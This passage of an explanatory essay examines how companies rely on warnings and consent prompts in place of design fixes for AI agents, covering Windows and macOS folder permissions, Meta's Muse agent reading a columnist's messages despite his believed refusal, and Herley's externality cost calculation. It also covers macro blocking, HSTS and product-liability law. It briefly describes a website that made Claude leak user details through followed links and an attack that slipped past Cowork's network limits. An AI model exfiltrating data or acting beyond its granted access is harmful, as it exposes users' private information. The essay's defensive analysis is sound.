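Criticism of the original notice later led Microsoft to tighten access to files as well, with a safer default but also another prompt. Windows Report's *Windows 11 AI File Access Triggers Backlash, Microsoft Adds Consent Prompts* reports that agents can't open six personal folders by default, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures, and that Windows asks the user for consent when an agent requests access.

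The new default protects people who never give consent, but it is less useful for those who do. An agent with permission to read the Documents folder can read a tax return stored there, and the consent prompt appears before anyone knows whether the agent will later encounter an attacker's instructions.

### Apple and Full Disk Access

Apple's problem was with other companies' agents. Full Disk Access is a macOS permission that lets an app read almost everything on the computer, including mail, messages and browsing history. Apple created it mainly for backup software, but Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that makers of desktop agents often encourage users to grant it.

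In September 2026, the technology columnist Jason Aten wrote that Meta's Muse agent had been able to read his messages, although he thought he had denied it permission. Meta replied that he must have opted in. The dispute shows how a permission can let a company shift blame to users who switched it on, whether or not they understood what they were allowing.

Apple responded in early October with a statement, reprinted in No Film School's *Here's Why Apple is Issuing a Warning*, that some developers were exposing people's data without their "full knowledge and understanding". Apple promised to let users grant such access only through "very explicit user action". Shivam (2026) points out in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* that apps could never give themselves this permission. Users already had to add the app in the system settings, so Apple was planning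 to make an existing decision more explicit.

The new controls appeared in November in macOS 27.3 beta 2. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the steps. When the user adds an app, the default button is "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the folders the user selects. To grant full access, the user has to choose "Bypass System Protections" instead, then click a separate red button for each type of data at risk before they can turn on the permission. They then enter their password and confirm. A red stop sign stays next to the app in the settings afterward.

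The folder option is a structural fix for anyone who uses it. An agent restricted to a folder of invoices can't read the user's messages, even if an attacker takes it over. The red buttons only warn users, and Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* notes that they won't stop people from granting full access.

The default button will probably matter more than the extra clicks, as it did with browser warnings. The red buttons may work better than ordinary extra clicks because each one names a type of data. Nobody has published figures on how many Mac users grant access to folders instead of full access.

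The folder option has other weaknesses. Tsai explains that an app can't tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has granted, so its developer has to guide the user through the settings with written instructions. If an agent keeps failing because it can't access a folder, some people will probably grant it full access. The change also applies only to new requests, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026), so agents that already have full access keep it.

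Some developers think Apple has used warnings where it should have offered narrower permissions. *macOS 27.3*, an article on the German site ifun.de, reports criticism from Wojciech Kulik, who examined the dialogs for a related permission that lets one app control others. Window managers and keyboard tools need this permission, and granting it now takes nine clicks. Kulik objects that the dialogs mix what the permission allows with what a malicious app might do, such as getting into the user's bank account through the browser. Apple shows the same text for apps from its own store, although stricter limits apply to them.

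Here a warning only partly replaces a more precise control, because Apple also added limits on folders and apps in the same update. The false alarms may be the more serious problem. When a window manager sets off the same red dialogs as an AI agent, people learn that the dialogs mean little. Help Net Security also describes complaints about a menu bar reminder that appears whenever an app uses system-level control. Testers could not dismiss it, even for apps they had long trusted.

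In early December, the update was still in testing and was expected to be released that month, according to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*. The third test version no longer let people turn off some of the new protections.

### Warnings that companies have replaced

Several companies have replaced a warning with a fix, which suggests that warnings don't generally displace fixes. In macOS 27, Apple removed a prompt that had appeared when an app tried to open certain data belonging to another developer's apps. According to Apple's release notes, quoted in The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026), macOS now denies such access by default. Users can still allow it in the settings, but no longer by reflexively clicking a dialog.

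Anthropic closed another data-theft path in a similar way. Researchers had built a website that got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the links it followed. Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. Anthropic gave up a useful function instead of asking users to watch the links. The company said it had already discovered the problem itself.

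Claude Code's move from permission prompts to automated review is also evidence against the idea that companies warn users instead of working on fixes, since Anthropic developed an alternative even though it already had the prompts. But automated review is also an imperfect control and does not fix the underlying flaw.

These examples mostly involve prompts that interrupted people. Such prompts annoy customers and slow down the product, so companies have a reason of their own to remove them. That reason doesn't apply to a sentence on a help page, which takes almost no effort to keep. If companies do warn users instead of fixing flaws, they therefore probably do it more often with passive notices, such as the advice to monitor Cowork. No one has tested this, and a few well-known cases can't show how often companies leave warnings in place.

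### Who pays for a warning

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) why companies may ask too much of users. An externality is a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. Security advice can take up the time of millions of people, with almost no burden on whoever wrote it. Herley argued that users who ignore such advice are often behaving rationally, because the effort of following it would outweigh the harm the attacks do to them.

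His calculation compares the time people spend on a precaution with the time an attack would cost them. If an attack affects a share p of users each year and costs each victim L hours, the most time that a precaution can be worth per day is:

p × L ÷ 365

In Herley's example, an attack affects 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. If following the advice to prevent it takes each user more than about one second a day, users as a group lose more time to the advice than they would to the attack, even if the advice works perfectly.

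If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, each prompt would be worth about a hundredth of a second of the user's time. More serious harm justifies more time. A stolen tax return, for example, could lead to years of trouble with identity theft. If the victim would give up 1,000 hours to avoid that, the time worth spending rises to about 99 seconds a day, or one second per prompt, which is still too little to read a command and think about it.

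The same reasoning shows why a company might prefer a warning to a fix. If a million people each answer ten prompts a day and spend five seconds on each, they spend almost 13,900 hours a day in total. If engineers could make the prompts unnecessary with 10,000 hours of work, users would save more time than that within a day. But the company would have to pay for all of the engineering work, and it loses very little when users spend time on prompts.

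Herley identifies a motive for companies to warn users instead of fixing a flaw, but doesn't prove that they act on it. Competition can discourage warnings if customers leave a product that interrupts them too often. A fix can also have drawbacks for users, as CaMeL does when it completes fewer tasks. A fair comparison has to count those drawbacks along with the time users spend on prompts.

### How Microsoft blocked Office macros

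Microsoft's handling of Office macros is one of the best precedents, because the company warned users about the danger for many years before blocking it. A macro is a small program inside a document. Criminals sent out Word and Excel files whose macros installed malware. Office showed a yellow bar saying that it had disabled the macros, with an "Enable Content" button. The attackers only had to write a document that persuaded people to click the button.

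In February 2022, Microsoft announced that five Office programs would block macros in files from the internet by default. The new red warning bar has no button to enable the macros, so users who want to run them have to change the file's properties first.

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), a report by the security company Proofpoint, found that the use of macros in the attack campaigns the company tracked fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the use of container files (such as ISO disk images and RAR archives) and Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. Containers appealed to attackers because Office recognises a file from the internet by a tag that Windows adds to the download, and files inside a container might not carry the tag.

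These figures don't isolate the effect of the block. Microsoft only began introducing it in April 2022, paused it in July after customers complained, and resumed later that month. Much of the decline therefore came before most users had the block, presumably because attackers were preparing for it. Microsoft had also disabled an older type of macro by default in January. Proofpoint counted campaigns, not victims, so its figures don't show how many infections the change prevented.

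Attackers had relied on the "Enable Content" button for years, and they began to abandon macros once they expected it to disappear. The macro block was still useful, because the shortcut files and disk images they turned to are less familiar to office workers than spreadsheets. Agent makers should expect similar changes in tactics. For example, Cowork's network restrictions blocked most destinations, so the attack used one that was still open.

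In 2016, Microsoft began offering companies a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet, but it kept the warning as the default for six more years. The warning may have made this delay easier to accept. But many businesses also depended on macros, and the complaints in 2022 show that blocking them caused real problems. We don't know how Microsoft weighed these reasons, so we can't tell how much of the delay was due to the warning.

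### Certificate errors that users cannot override

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) gave browsers a more precise way to replace a warning. A website that uses HSTS requires browsers to connect to it only over secure connections for a set period. If the site's certificate then fails the browser's check, the browser blocks the connection and offers no link to continue. The HSTS standard, published in 2012, explicitly advises against letting users bypass the error, because they might click through during a real attack.

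This solves part of the problem with ordinary certificate warnings. The browser still can't tell an attack from an expired certificate, but the website's owner promises to keep the certificate valid, so the browser can reasonably treat every failure as dangerous. The owner, who makes this decision, also understands it better than a visitor who only wants to read a page.

In Herley's terms, HSTS also returns the burden of a site's mistakes to the owner, who can fix them. If a site without HSTS lets its certificate expire, visitors have to decide whether to ignore the warning. With HSTS, nobody can get in, so the owner has a strong reason to fix the problem at once.

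A browser normally learns that a site uses HSTS on the first secure visit, so an attacker can interfere before then. Browser makers reduce this gap with a built-in list of sites that always require a secure connection. On sites that never adopt HSTS, visitors still decide whether to continue past a warning.

An agent could follow the same pattern. A payroll service could declare that no agent may send its records to an outside address, and the agent's software would block any attempt without asking anyone. But a fixed rule works better for data that should never be sent out than for data the user sometimes has to share. A certificate either passes a check or fails it, whereas sending a tax return to a stranger can be safe or disastrous depending on who the stranger is.

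### What the law says about warnings

American product-liability law once gave warnings great weight. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of the law, said that a seller could assume people would read and follow a warning, and that a product was not defective if following the warning made it safe to use.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) rejects this view. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. The commentary adds that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design, because warnings may not reach people, and people may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow them. These reasons closely resemble the findings on agents.

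The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to mount a tyre on a wheel of the wrong size, despite a clear warning on the tyre, and it exploded. The court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design was available. By the same logic, a warning on a help page would not excuse a flaw such as Cowork's if a restriction to the user's own account was a reasonable alternative.

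A lawsuit based on that logic would face several obstacles. The Restatement is not binding, and its definition of a product centres on physical objects, so how far it applies to software is unsettled. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed against Character Technologies, but other courts may decide differently. Product liability mainly covers injuries and property damage, and someone whose agent leaks a tax return has usually suffered neither. The plaintiff must also normally show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is easier for a specific security gap than for prompt injection as a whole.

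European law is clearer about software. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. According to its introductory text, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to provide security updates that were within its control. An attacker's exploitation of a defect does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

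Clicking to approve an action could still affect a user's compensation, because courts may reduce or refuse it if the user's own fault contributed to the damage. A company might argue that someone who approved a clearly described transfer was at fault. The user could answer that the product's design made such a mistake likely by showing hundreds of harmless prompts beforehand. It is not yet clear how courts will treat that argument.

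The directive's biggest limit is the kind of harm it covers. Individuals can claim compensation for injury, property damage and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. A leak does not count as destruction of data and falls mostly under data protection law. Someone could therefore have a claim under the directive if their agent deleted family photos, but not if it sent their tax return to a stranger.
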